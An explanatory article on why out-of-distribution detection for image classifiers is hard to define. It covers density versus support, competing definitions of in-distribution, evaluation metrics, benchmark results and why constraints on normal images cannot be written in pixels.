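# Why it is hard to say what makes an image out-of-distribution

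## Images as points in a high-dimensional space, and the task of detecting outliers

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of noticing when a machine-learning model receives an input unlike its training data. An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Its "distribution" is the source of its training images, including the cameras, places and objects involved and the rules used to select the pictures. An image from that source is in-distribution (ID), and any other image is out-of-distribution (OOD), or an outlier, though researchers disagree on how to define "from that source" precisely. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) date the term to 2017 and consider older fields such as anomaly detection and novelty detection closely related.

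Missing an outlier can be dangerous because a classifier returns an answer for every image, and a car that acts on a confident wrong answer may fail to brake. Yang and colleagues want a driving system to warn the driver and hand over control when it encounters an object absent from its training data. The system can do this only if some test flags the image.

A blue stop sign shows why such a test is hard to write. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) notes that many people would intuitively class one as OOD because stop signs are typically red. A person can easily state that rule, but a classifier's input is an array of numbers, and nobody can specify which arrays are pictures of stop signs, so the rule can't be written as a test on the array. The rule also doesn't hold everywhere. Jalopnik's *Why Hawaii Has Blue Stop Signs* describes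 blue octagons that tell drivers on private property to stop, and in Japan the sign is a red triangle. A Hawaiian sign is an outlier for a classifier that learned from German roads, but it may be ordinary for one that learned from car parks in Honolulu.

### An image as a list of numbers

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255, which give the brightness of red, green and blue. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a collection of small photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels and stored as 3,072 bytes: 1,024 red values, row by row, then 1,024 green values, then 1,024 blue ones. The top-left pixel therefore occupies positions 1, 1,025 and 2,049 of the list. If those positions hold 255, 0 and 0, the pixel is pure red. Paint that looks pure red in bright light might give 90, 20 and 25 in shadow.

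The list can also serve as coordinates. Two numbers specify a point on a map, three specify a point in a room, and 3,072 specify a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Every possible 32-by-32 colour image is one point in that space, and a training set is a collection of these points.

The training images occupy a tiny fraction of this space. With 256 choices in each of 3,072 positions, there are 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, possible images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The gap grows with image size. At 224 by 224 pixels, the size Kirchheim and Ortmeier use for photographs of faces, an image has 150,528 values, and there are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁰ possible images.

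Almost all possible arrays of pixel values look like television static, which is what a computer produces when it picks every value at random. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, generate 10,000 such noise images as one set of test outliers. Recognisable photographs occupy a tiny part of the space, and the training images are a sparse sample of that part. For nearly every point it might have to classify, a detector therefore has no example to rely on.

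### Distribution, density, probability and support

A probability distribution specifies how likely each outcome or set of outcomes is. For a fair die, each face has probability one sixth. For images, the outcomes are pictures produced by a repeatable process, such as driving through German towns with a camera and cropping the traffic signs out of the recording. The distribution specifies how often, in the long run, these pictures fall into any given set. For example, two per cent of the crops might show a stop sign.

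The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes it can produce. The support of a die roll is the numbers 1 to 6, so 7 lies outside it. Support ignores how rare an outcome is, so it can fail as a boundary for normal images. A bell curve, for example, extends over every number, so its support is the whole number line. If a camera adds a little bell-curve noise to every pixel, any array of pixel values becomes possible in principle, and the support excludes nothing.

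Density is needed for quantities that vary continuously. The probability that a person is exactly 1.7 metres tall is zero, and only a range of heights can have a probability above zero. Density is probability per unit of length, or per unit of volume when there are several dimensions. The probability of a region is the density multiplied by the region's size, or the integral of the density over the region if the density varies. Pixel values are whole numbers, but researchers who model images often treat them as continuous, and their models then return a density for each image.

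A region can have a high probability density but a small total probability, as an invented one-dimensional example shows. Suppose each photograph is described only by its average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. One photograph in a hundred comes from a faulty camera whose pictures always have a brightness between 0.5000 and 0.5001. The other 99% are spread evenly over the rest of the scale.

- In the faulty camera's interval, the density is 0.01 / 0.0001 = 100.
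- Everywhere else, it is 0.99 / 0.9999, or about 0.99.

The density in the narrow interval is about a hundred times higher, yet a random photograph has only a 1% chance of falling there. (A density of 100 is possible because densities, unlike probabilities, can exceed 1.) Sorting these photographs from highest to lowest density would put the faulty camera's output at the top.

This effect is far stronger in many dimensions because volume shrinks much faster as a region gets smaller. Shortening the edges of a cube by 10% leaves 73% of its volume in three dimensions, but less than one part in 10 to the power 140 in 3,072 dimensions. A region can therefore have a very high density and still hold almost no probability, and the typical set, where nearly all the probability lies, rarely includes the points of highest density.

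### From pixels to class probabilities

Most detectors use an existing image classifier, which is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose constants, called weights, are set by training. Kirchheim and Ortmeier divide the network into two parts. The feature extractor turns the pixel values into another list of numbers, called features, often a few hundred or a few thousand of them. The classification head combines the features into one raw score, called a logit, for each class. For example, a network that classifies 43 kinds of traffic sign outputs 43 logits.

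Training determines what each feature measures, by keeping whatever helps to tell the classes apart. One feature may respond to red rims, but many respond to mixtures of colour, texture and position that have no name. Kirchheim and Ortmeier describe such representations as entangled and opaque. An engineer therefore cannot simply look up the feature for "red" and attach a rule to it.

A last formula, the softmax, converts logits into class probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

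probability of class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_N))

where zᵢ is the logit of class i and N is the number of classes. Take a toy network with three classes, "stop", "give way" and "no entry", and logits of 5, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and they add up to 158.5. The class probabilities are then 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Logits of −5, −8 and −9 give the same percentages as 5, 2 and 1, so a classifier can still label a photograph of a cat a stop sign with 93.6% confidence when the photograph scores poorly on all three classes. The probabilities of the known classes always add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for "none of these". This design relies on what Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, that test images come from the same distribution as the training images.

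### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

A detector computes an outlier score D(x) for each image x and flags the image as an outlier when D(x) reaches a threshold τ. A simple score is the negative of the largest class probability, which is −0.936 for the toy example above. This score is higher when the classifier is less confident. Other detectors compute their scores from a density, from features or, as Kirchheim and Ortmeier do for traffic signs, from rules about colour and shape.

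Liang and colleagues state the test of a detector in terms of two distributions, P for ID images and Q for outliers. Images arrive from a mixture of both, and the detector has to judge from the image alone which of the two it came from. In experiments, unused images from the training collection stand in for P, and a different collection stands in for Q. Suppose that a detector gives ten test images these scores:

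| Images | Outlier scores |
|---|---|
| Five ID images | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 |
| Five OOD images | 0.15, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.95 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD image gets a higher score than a random ID image. The curve plots the rate of outliers caught against the rate of false alarms as the threshold moves, and counting pairs gives the same area. There are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs here. The outlier at 0.15 scores higher than two ID images, the one at 0.50 scores higher than four, and the remaining three score higher than all five. The outlier therefore has the higher score in 2 + 4 + 15 = 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 84%. Guessing gives 50%. Below 50%, the detector tends to rank outliers as more normal than the ID images.

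FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when the threshold is high enough to accept 95% of ID images. With only five ID images, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must be just above 0.60. The outliers at 0.15 and 0.50 fall below it, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%. An engineer can set this threshold from ID images alone, but measuring how many outliers the detector accepts requires collecting some, and the result applies only to those collected.

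The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same detector. If the highest ID score rises from 0.60 to 0.90, AUROC falls from 84% to 76% while FPR95 doubles from 40% to 80%, because that one unusual ID image raises the threshold for every image. In a real case, Liang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used its largest class probability to detect pictures cropped from another collection. AUROC was 95.3%, which sounds close to perfect, but FPR95 was 34.7%, so the detector missed about one outlier in three.

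Published FPR95 figures can't always be compared directly, because the name is used for two quantities. "FPR" stands for false positive rate, and Liang and colleagues count ID images as the positives. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that compares about 40 detection methods, counts outliers as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of outliers. On the ten scores above, the threshold would have to drop to 0.15, which would wrongly flag three of the five ID images and give an FPR95 of 60% instead of 40%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

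Neither measure reflects how rare outliers are. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 images from a camera are outliers, and the detector has an FPR95 of 40%. At the FPR95 threshold, it flags 60 of the outliers and 5% of the 99,900 ordinary images, which is 4,995 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 84 is genuine, so a driver who had to take over at every alarm would soon switch the system off.

### The image collections

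Research on outlier detection relies on a few public image datasets, and the same dataset often supplies the normal images in one experiment and the outliers in another.

- **CIFAR-10**: 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles, by Krizhevsky's count.
- **SVHN** (Street View House Numbers): more than 600,000 digits cropped from house numbers in Google Street View, according to Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets.
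- **MNIST**: 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, which Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, call the most widely used testbed in deep learning at the time.
- **FashionMNIST**: 70,000 grey images of clothes, shoes and bags from the online shop Zalando, which Xiao and colleagues made in the same size and format so that it could replace MNIST.
- **ImageNet**: a collection behind the yearly recognition contest that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe; Zhang and colleagues use its version with 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images.
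- **GTSRB** (German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark): about 40,000 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes, in Kirchheim and Ortmeier's description.
- **CelebA**: about 200,000 photographs of faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "young" or "grey hair"; *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced the labels, more than eight million in all.

The class names omit much of how each dataset was put together. Xiao and colleagues excluded white products from FashionMNIST because they barely stood out against the pale background of the shop's photographs. A photograph of a white T-shirt therefore fits the class "T-shirt/top", even though the process that selected the training images would have excluded it.

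## What "in-distribution" can mean

Researchers use at least five definitions of "in-distribution", and they conflict even on ordinary pictures. For a classifier trained on FashionMNIST, for example, a photograph of a white T-shirt is in-distribution if the definition depends on the image's class, but out-of-distribution if it depends on how the dataset's images were selected.

### Five definitions

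Let p be the density of the source of the training images, f the classifier, and Ω(x) the correct label of an image x. The image x is in-distribution

1. by density, if p(x) ≥ t for some chosen threshold t;
2. by support, if the source gives some probability to every neighbourhood of x, however small;
3. by class, if Ω(x) is one of the labels in the training set;
4. by correctness, if f(x) = Ω(x);
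5. by operating domain, if the camera took x under conditions that the system's written specification allows.

Density and support part ways over rare images. If an engineer sets t so that 95% of the source's images pass, then 5% of perfectly genuine images fail, while the support definition accepts every one of them. (Density has a worse flaw, which a later section explains: the images with the highest density may not look normal at all.)

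Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed one that is close to the support definition. They call one distribution OOD relative to another if, for any share below 100%, some region holds more than that share of the first distribution's probability and practically none of the second's. The definition compares whole distributions of image-label pairs rather than single images. In their example, a picture of a car is compared with a collection of animal pictures, where a car with the label "car" has zero density. If camera noise makes every array of pixels possible, the animal source could in principle produce the pixels of the car picture, but never with the label "car". Because the result depends mainly on the label, the definition gives the same answer in this example as the class definition.

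Most published experiments use the class definition. It depends on the distinction between semantic shift and covariate shift, which *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines formally. Under semantic shift, the test images have labels that never occur in training. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. Fog is a covariate shift because a dog in fog is still a dog, while a giraffe shown to a classifier of dogs and vehicles is a semantic shift.

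Even this distinction can depend on how the classes are described. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky point out that a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat belongs to a new class if the classes are dogs and vehicles, but is only an unusual animal if they are animals and vehicles. Another difficulty, discussed in the next section, is that nobody can write "depicts a dog" as a condition on pixels.

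*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a network's scope as the set of images it classifies correctly. A network can only output labels it was trained on, so every image in its scope depicts a trained class. This definition is therefore narrower than one that includes every image of a trained class, unless the network makes no errors on those classes.

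The fifth definition comes from safety engineering and uses the operational design domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains that this domain combines descriptions of the environment and the system. It sets bounds on conditions such as rainfall and wind speed, and the safety guarantees hold only within those bounds. Because the bounds concern the circumstances in which a picture was taken, the pixels may not show whether it meets them. A close-up of a stop sign could have been taken in Germany, inside a German car's domain, or just across the border, outside it.

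### Six hard cases

The table applies all five definitions to the same images. The blurred photograph, the cartoon and the dinosaur are inputs to a network trained on CIFAR-10, the pool table to one trained on ImageNet, and the two traffic signs to one trained on the German signs of GTSRB. The operating domains, which are invented, are "photographs from a working camera in good light" for the first four images and "public roads in Germany" for the signs. The density and support columns ignore camera noise.

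| Image | Density | Support | Class | Correctness | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph blurred by degrees | Depends on t | In, if the source's cameras ever blur that much | In while the object is recognisable | In until the network errs | Out once the blur means a faulty camera |
| A cartoon dog | Out | Out, if the source holds only photographs | In | Depends on the network | Out |
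| A statue of a dinosaur | Out | Out | Out | Out | In |
| A pool ball on a pool table | In | In | In as "pool table", out as "pool ball" | Depends on which label counts as correct | In |
| A blue stop sign | Out | Out, if no such sign stood on the filmed roads | In | Depends on the network | In on a German road, out in Hawaii |
| A rare but genuine training image of a sign | Out, if p(x) < t | In | In | Usually in | In |

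Guérin and colleagues call a dinosaur clearly OOD for CIFAR-10, but the dinosaur statue is still within the operating domain, because this document limits the camera and the light and doesn't mention subjects. A longer document could list permitted subjects, but one for a car can hardly list everything that might stand beside a road.

When images are damaged gradually, for example by brightening or blurring, there is no obvious point at which they become OOD. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps and recorded the accuracy of a ResNet-34, a common type of image classifier. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. At factor 2 the network is clearly less accurate but still right four times out of five, so one could reasonably call those images either normal or OOD. With strong damage, it also becomes unclear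 whether a washed-out picture of a dog should still be labeled "dog".

Photographs that show two labelled objects are a problem for anyone building an out-of-distribution test set. In *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) wanted to use classes from the full ImageNet collection as outliers for networks trained on its 1,000-class version. They dropped classes like "pool ball", which isn't a trained class, because most of the photographs also show a pool table, which is. They let users decide whether to include look-alikes. The viceroy butterfly, for example, mimics the monarch, which is a trained class, and each of the 525 networks they studied labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. Their software counts viceroys as outliers by default, because an expert can tell the two apart, but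 users who don't care about the difference can exclude them.

*Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025), a paper on image generators, calls a combination of concepts compositionally out-of-distribution if each concept occurs in training but the combination never does. The blue stop sign fits this description when the concepts are colour and shape, because German traffic signs include blue ones and an octagonal one but no blue octagon. The sign is not out-of-distribution under the class definition, since it still means "stop".

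If an image is in-distribution only when the model classifies it correctly, then even some training images are out-of-distribution. The ResNet-34 that Guérin and colleagues used misclassifies 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on.

Class membership can also be uncertain because the classes have no written definitions. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a collection of scanned documents whose creators never published definitions of its sixteen categories. Later researchers used receipts and business cards as outliers for classifiers trained on the collection. But the "budget" category contains receipts and the "resume" category contains business cards, so a detector that correctly accepted them as in-distribution would have been scored as wrong.

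### Detecting errors instead

Guérin and colleagues conclude that the in-distribution set is not well defined. They cite other researchers' finding that, because images have so many dimensions, even ordinary test images almost never lie between the training images. A network therefore has to extrapolate to nearly every new image, and only the training images are indisputably in-distribution. Anyone who builds a benchmark must choose what to count as out-of-distribution, and Guérin and colleagues find three different choices in the literature: new classes, covariate shift, and adversarial attacks, which are tiny deliberate changes that make a network fail.

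In their view, asking people which images are out-of-distribution doesn't help much. One benchmark kept only the images that two human annotators independently labelled as outliers for ImageNet. This removes the borderline images, which are the ones in dispute. Also, an image that is hard for a person may be easy for a network.

One unambiguous definition calls a set of images OOD when the network's accuracy on it drops below a threshold that the user picks. The CIFAR-10 images at brightness factor 2 narrowly count as in-distribution if the threshold is 80%, but are OOD if it is 85%. However, this definition applies only to whole sets of images, so it can't be used to decide whether a single image is OOD.

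Their second objection is that outliers are not always the images a network gets wrong, which would be true even if everyone agreed on the boundary. Engineers want to detect outliers because they expect the network to fail on them. But a network also fails on some normal images, such as an unaltered frog that the ResNet-34 called a ship, and it succeeds on some abnormal ones. Guérin and colleagues built 27 sets of outliers, nine each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and SVHN, and ran two types of network on them. They then simulated a perfect outlier detector by looking up which set each image came from. When the outliers were new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It did worse with covariate shift and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

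The share of a network's errors that an outlier detector can catch depends on how many of the images come from new classes. A network that is 93.7% accurate makes 630 errors on 10,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. If we add 10,000 images of new classes, the network must get all of them wrong. A perfect outlier detector catches those 10,000 errors and misses the other 630, about 6% of the total. If we add only 100 images of new classes, which is closer to what a deployed camera might encounter, the same detector misses 630 of 730 errors, or 86%.

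Guérin and colleagues therefore propose to judge a detector by whether it catches wrong predictions, whatever their cause. Labelled test sets already contain the information needed to do this. The proposal also affects how to build a detector. Many detectors learn what normal images look like from the whole training set, but it makes little sense to include images that the network gets wrong. When Guérin and colleagues left those images out for one detector, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, a small but statistically clear improvement, and the share of its alarms that were justified barely changed.

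A drawback of this proposal is that "in-distribution" now describes an image and a network together. Guérin and colleagues acknowledge that a network with a different design or different weights has a different scope and needs a different ideal detector. Retraining a car's network would change which road scenes count as normal, even if nothing on the road had changed. The scope also includes images the network classifies correctly by luck, such as the tenth that a network gets right when it guesses blindly among ten equally common classes.

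A benchmark that depends on one network can also mislead people who use another. Galil and colleagues give the example of ImageNet-O, a set of outliers chosen because they were hard for one network, ResNet-50. Every other network they tested did better on it than ResNet-50, and many did quite well, but these results reflect how the set was made more than how good the networks are. They keep the dependence in their own work but build a separate benchmark for each network, with eleven levels of difficulty.

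Some users also want to find new classes for their own sake. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky mention data collection and systems that keep learning after release. Such a system needs to detect new kinds of object, and a detector that also flags every misclassified dog would do this poorly.

### Letting the application decide

The survey by Yang and colleagues says that whoever builds a detector should define "distribution" according to the application. For most tasks they recommend the distribution of labels, meaning the class definition. A classifier is supposed to recognise a dog in fog, so a detector shouldn't reject the picture. They make exceptions for game-playing programs, which aren't meant to work outside their training environment, and for high-risk or privacy-sensitive uses such as medical imaging, where a model should perhaps refuse anything that deviates from its training data. To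 cover all these cases, they describe outliers as inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize".

This works well for a team with one product. It works less well for the research literature, where different papers give the same images opposite labels. Papers often disagree about two altered versions of ImageNet. ImageNet-C adds blur, noise and other damage to the original photographs, and ImageNet-R shows ImageNet classes as cartoons, origami, tattoos and toys. Zhang and colleagues count both as in-distribution in what they call the full-spectrum setting, because a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. *COOkeD* (2025) applies the same rule to covariate shift in general. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts both collections as outliers and rewards a detector for flagging them. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a benchmark of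 faces in several visual styles, uses both rules, so a change of style makes an image OOD in one of its tasks and leaves it in-distribution in another. A detector that scores perfectly under one rule would fail badly under the other.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) doubt that a general boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images is possible. They argue that fixing one in advance would already require a perfect detector. They define outliers separately for each experiment. For example, when a network has trained only on photographs of unmarked skin, photographs of skin with ink marks count as outliers.

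### Which kind of shift detectors react to

If "in-distribution" means belonging to one of the training classes, a detector should flag new classes and ignore changes of style. Older test sets couldn't show whether detectors do this, because their outliers usually differed from the training images in both class and style. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD to separate the two kinds of change.

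They started from ImageNet-21K, the full collection, whose roughly 21,000 classes come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. The 1,000 training classes come from the same collection and the same gathering process, so other classes from it should differ in subject and not much in style. They then removed everything that was not clearly a new class:

- They dropped the 1,000 training classes together with every broader or narrower term. "Frozen dessert" had to go because of "ice cream".
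- They dropped all living things, because WordNet classifies these inconsistently. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, a trained class, but the tree doesn't connect the two.
- They dropped classes that count as new only on a narrow description of the trained ones, like the cat shown to a classifier of dogs and vehicles.
- They spent 20 hours choosing classes that a person can tell apart from the trained ones. This excluded pairs such as violin and viola, or scuba diver and Aqualung, the breathing apparatus that nearly every scuba diver in the pictures is wearing.

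After another six hours removing mislabelled pictures, they had 31,807 images in 637 classes. This dataset is a clean test of the class definition because they removed doubtful cases, such as violas, but a deployed system will encounter them.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky then ran nine detectors on 13 networks. One test compared ImageNet-OOD, which has ordinary photographs of new objects, with ImageNet-R, which shows known objects in unusual styles. A good detector would give the new objects higher outlier scores. All nine detectors had an AUROC below 50%, so they tended to give a cartoon of a known object a higher score than a photograph of an unknown one. The simplest detector, which uses the largest class probability, had the highest AUROC at 48.0%, and the lowest was 35.0%. When sketches replaced ImageNet-R, the lowest AUROC was 26.3%.

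A second result translates this into false alarms. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky set each threshold so that the detector rejected 75% of the new-class images, and counted how many correctly classified images it rejected along with them. Four of the detectors show the range:

| Detector | Ordinary ImageNet photographs | Damaged photographs (ImageNet-C) | Other styles (ImageNet-R) |
|---|---|---|---|
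| Largest class probability | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Energy, which combines all the logits | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ViM, which uses both features and logits | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| KNN, which measures distance to similar training images | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

The more elaborate detectors reject more of the altered images but are only slightly better at telling ordinary ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-OOD. The best of the nine reached an AUROC of 80.7%, compared with 79.8% for the largest class probability. On OpenImage-O, an older test set from a different source, the lead was 5.5 points, so much of the apparent progress on that set may have come from detecting the change of source. When the task was to catch wrong predictions, as Guérin and colleagues recommend, the largest class probability beat all the others in every comparison.

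Part of the detectors' reaction to covariate shift has nothing to do with the training data. In another experiment, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky ran detectors on five networks with random weights, which had never seen a training image. For such a network no image is more normal than any other, so AUROC should be about 50%, and on ImageNet-OOD it was. Yet the detectors still scored blurred images as outliers and noisy ones as normal. This makes it hard to defend the detectors by limiting the operating domain to images from a working camera, even though flagging a blurred photograph would then be correct.

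Later work found the same sensitivity in newer systems. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested detectors based on CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. Their AUROC was more than 20% lower when the in-distribution images came from ImageNet-C instead of the original ImageNet. Fine-tuning the detectors on a few examples made them depend even more on the style of those examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that training a network to be unsure about collected outliers helps it detect new classes but can make it much worse at classifying known objects under covariate shift.

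Detectors don't react consistently to covariate shift. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detection methods on images with foreign marks, and most methods' results depended on the mark's colour. With a network that classifies reddish skin lesions, one widely used detector had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink, although black looks less like anything in the training images. They suggest that this happens in detectors that work on features because colour also varies a lot among normal images, and many of these detectors discount the directions in which normal images vary most.

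Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the problem as a trade-off. A detector that uses fine detail catches subtle outliers but also reacts to noise, while one that summarises the whole image misses the subtle outliers. Their detector compares parts of objects, such as the handle and body of a basket, which is meant to average out the noise while keeping the detail that matters. They report about 55% fewer missed outliers on a test with closely related kinds of birds.

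### The written domain and the learned one

Hodge and colleagues show why a detector can't simply enforce a car maker's operating domain, even though using that written document to define what is normal seems to avoid most of these arguments. The document describes one region of the world, but the training data cover only part of that region, and the network learns most, but not all, of what the data contain.

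Their example is a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the written definition of the domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the network may never learn the sign if only a few training images show it. The network may also fail to learn a third sign that has plenty of training images, because of the training settings the engineers chose. The second and third signs are outliers for the network even though the written definition includes them.

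A detector built from training data can at best identify the region the data cover, so it may flag harmless changes and miss important ones. Hodge and colleagues cite a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. The detector may flag a black ceiling, though its color doesn't affect collision avoidance. They also mention that someone may import a car designed for American roads into Britain. The car is then outside its domain, but a single frame of empty motorway could look like its training data.

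Hodge and colleagues describe a gap between what designers intend a system to do and what they manage to specify in the document, because a complete and correct specification of an open environment is very hard to write. The document also excludes less as the system becomes more ambitious. If a car is meant to drive anywhere, its operating domain is the whole world, so nothing is out-of-distribution by the fifth definition, including signs that the network has never seen.

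Leaving the domain is not always dangerous. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "OOD" and "unsafe" as the same thing, because a system may handle an unfamiliar scene well. Outside the domain, the system loses its safety guarantee, since the engineers argued for its safety only under the written conditions. When safety engineers find a part of the domain with little data, they currently tend to narrow the requirements or the domain itself so that they guarantee less.

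## Why constraints on normal images are hard to write in pixels

When data come as a table with named columns, a computer can find conditions that normal rows satisfy. *Conformance Constraint Discovery* (Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that does this, with a table of airline flights as the main example. The last column below subtracts the departure time and the duration from the arrival time, counting clock times in minutes after midnight.

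| Date | Departure (DT) | Arrival (AT) | Duration in minutes (DUR) | AT − DT − DUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2 | 14:30 | 18:20 | 230 | 0 |
| July 22 | 09:05 | 12:15 | 195 | −5 |
| June 6 | 10:20 | 12:20 | 115 | 5 |
| May 19 | 11:10 | 13:05 | 117 | −2 |
| April 7 | 22:30 | 06:10 | 458 | −1,438 |

The first four flights took place by day, and their results are close enough to zero to satisfy the constraint −5 ≤ AT − DT − DUR ≤ 5. The fifth flight landed the next morning, but the table doesn't record arrival dates, so its result is 370 − 1,350 − 458 = −1,438, which violates the constraint. An engineer can see that the missing date caused this, because adding the 1,440 minutes of a day gives 2, which is within the bounds.

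### How the program finds constraints

The program looks for weighted sums of columns that hardly vary from row to row. A single column usually gives a weak constraint. Flights arrive at most hours of the day, for example, so a range wide enough for all the arrival times excludes very little. Fariha and colleagues illustrate the advantage of sums with the two-column rows (1, 1.1), (2, 1.7) and (3, 3.2). Separate ranges for the two columns allow the row (0, 4), although the columns are nearly equal in all three rows. The difference between the columns has a much narrower range, from −0.8 to 0.8, which excludes (0, 4) because its difference is −4.

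The program finds such sums with a version of principal component analysis, which produces uncorrelated weighted sums and ranks them by how much they vary. Fariha and colleagues give the most weight to the sums that vary least, whereas analysts normally keep those that vary most and discard the rest. They place the bounds of each constraint four standard deviations on either side of the mean, because a single odd row could move the bounds a long way if they used the smallest and largest values. A row outside the bounds gets a violation score, which rises from 0 towards 1 the more standard deviations it lies beyond them. The overnight flight lies 1,433 minutes beyond the bounds, or about 400 standard deviations, so its score is practically 1.

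Some constraints are hard to read. On the full table, which also lists the distance flown (DIS), the program found that 0.7 AT − 0.7 DT − 0.14 DUR − 0.07 DIS is close to zero. This combines the rule above with a second one, that a flight takes about 0.12 minutes per mile, the usual speed of an airliner.

Fariha and colleagues then tested whether violations predict errors. They trained a simple model on daytime flights to predict delays. On new daytime flights, the average violation was 0.02% and the model's average error was 18.9. On overnight flights, the average violation was 27.68% and the average error was 80.5. The program computed the violations without access to the model or the delays. For daytime flights, the arrival time is almost exactly the departure time plus the duration, so a model can use either one and fit the training data equally well. For overnight flights, the two differ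 by a day, so the prediction depends on which one the model happened to use.

The method has limits even in tables. Weighted sums miss curved relationships, and a few flights had a low violation but a large error. But the columns don't have to be familiar quantities like arrival times. In another test, the columns were 36 readings from motion sensors strapped to six parts of the body, and violations again rose as a classifier's accuracy fell. Each column still always came from the same sensor in the same place.

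### What a pixel lacks

An image has no columns of this kind. Position 500 in the list for a CIFAR-10 picture is always the red value of the pixel in row 16, column 20, but that pixel may show a frog's back in one photograph and the sky behind an aeroplane in the next. If the photographer moves the camera slightly, the frog's back moves to other positions in the list.

Fariha and colleagues' program could still run on 3,072 columns. The constraints it found would mostly limit the differences between neighbouring pixels, because neighbours in a photograph tend to have similar values. Television static would violate these constraints, but a photograph of a cat would satisfy them as well as one of a stop sign, because both are smooth.

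Researchers who try to prove that neural networks behave safely face the same divide between tables and images. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Its network receives five measurements, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft. One safety rule says that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must never report "clear of conflict". Engineers can write that rule as a range for each input and a condition on the output. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) points out that this works because the network receives the other aircraft's position and doesn't have to find it in an image.

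### The grounding argument

The difficulty with images can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. A constraint that a program can check on an image must be a condition on the array of pixel values, because the program receives nothing else.
2. What makes an image normal is a concept, such as "shows a stop sign".
3. Nobody knows a definition of that concept in terms of pixel values.
4. Defining the concept by its parts only introduces further concepts, for which nobody knows a pixel definition either.

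So nobody can at present write the constraint.

The first premise holds only when the camera is the car's sole source of information. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) compare two requirements for a car, "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" and "detect obstacles within 10 metres". They consider the first impossible to specify completely. An engineer can specify the second and program it without machine learning, because radar and laser scanners measure distance directly. Detecting every obstacle includes detecting every pedestrian, so the second requirement is enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting things. It isn't enough if a collision is unavoidable and the car must know which of two obstacles is a person.

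The second premise follows from the class definition of "in-distribution". Someone who defines it by density or support doesn't need the concept, but has to estimate the distribution instead, which later sections show is hard for other reasons.

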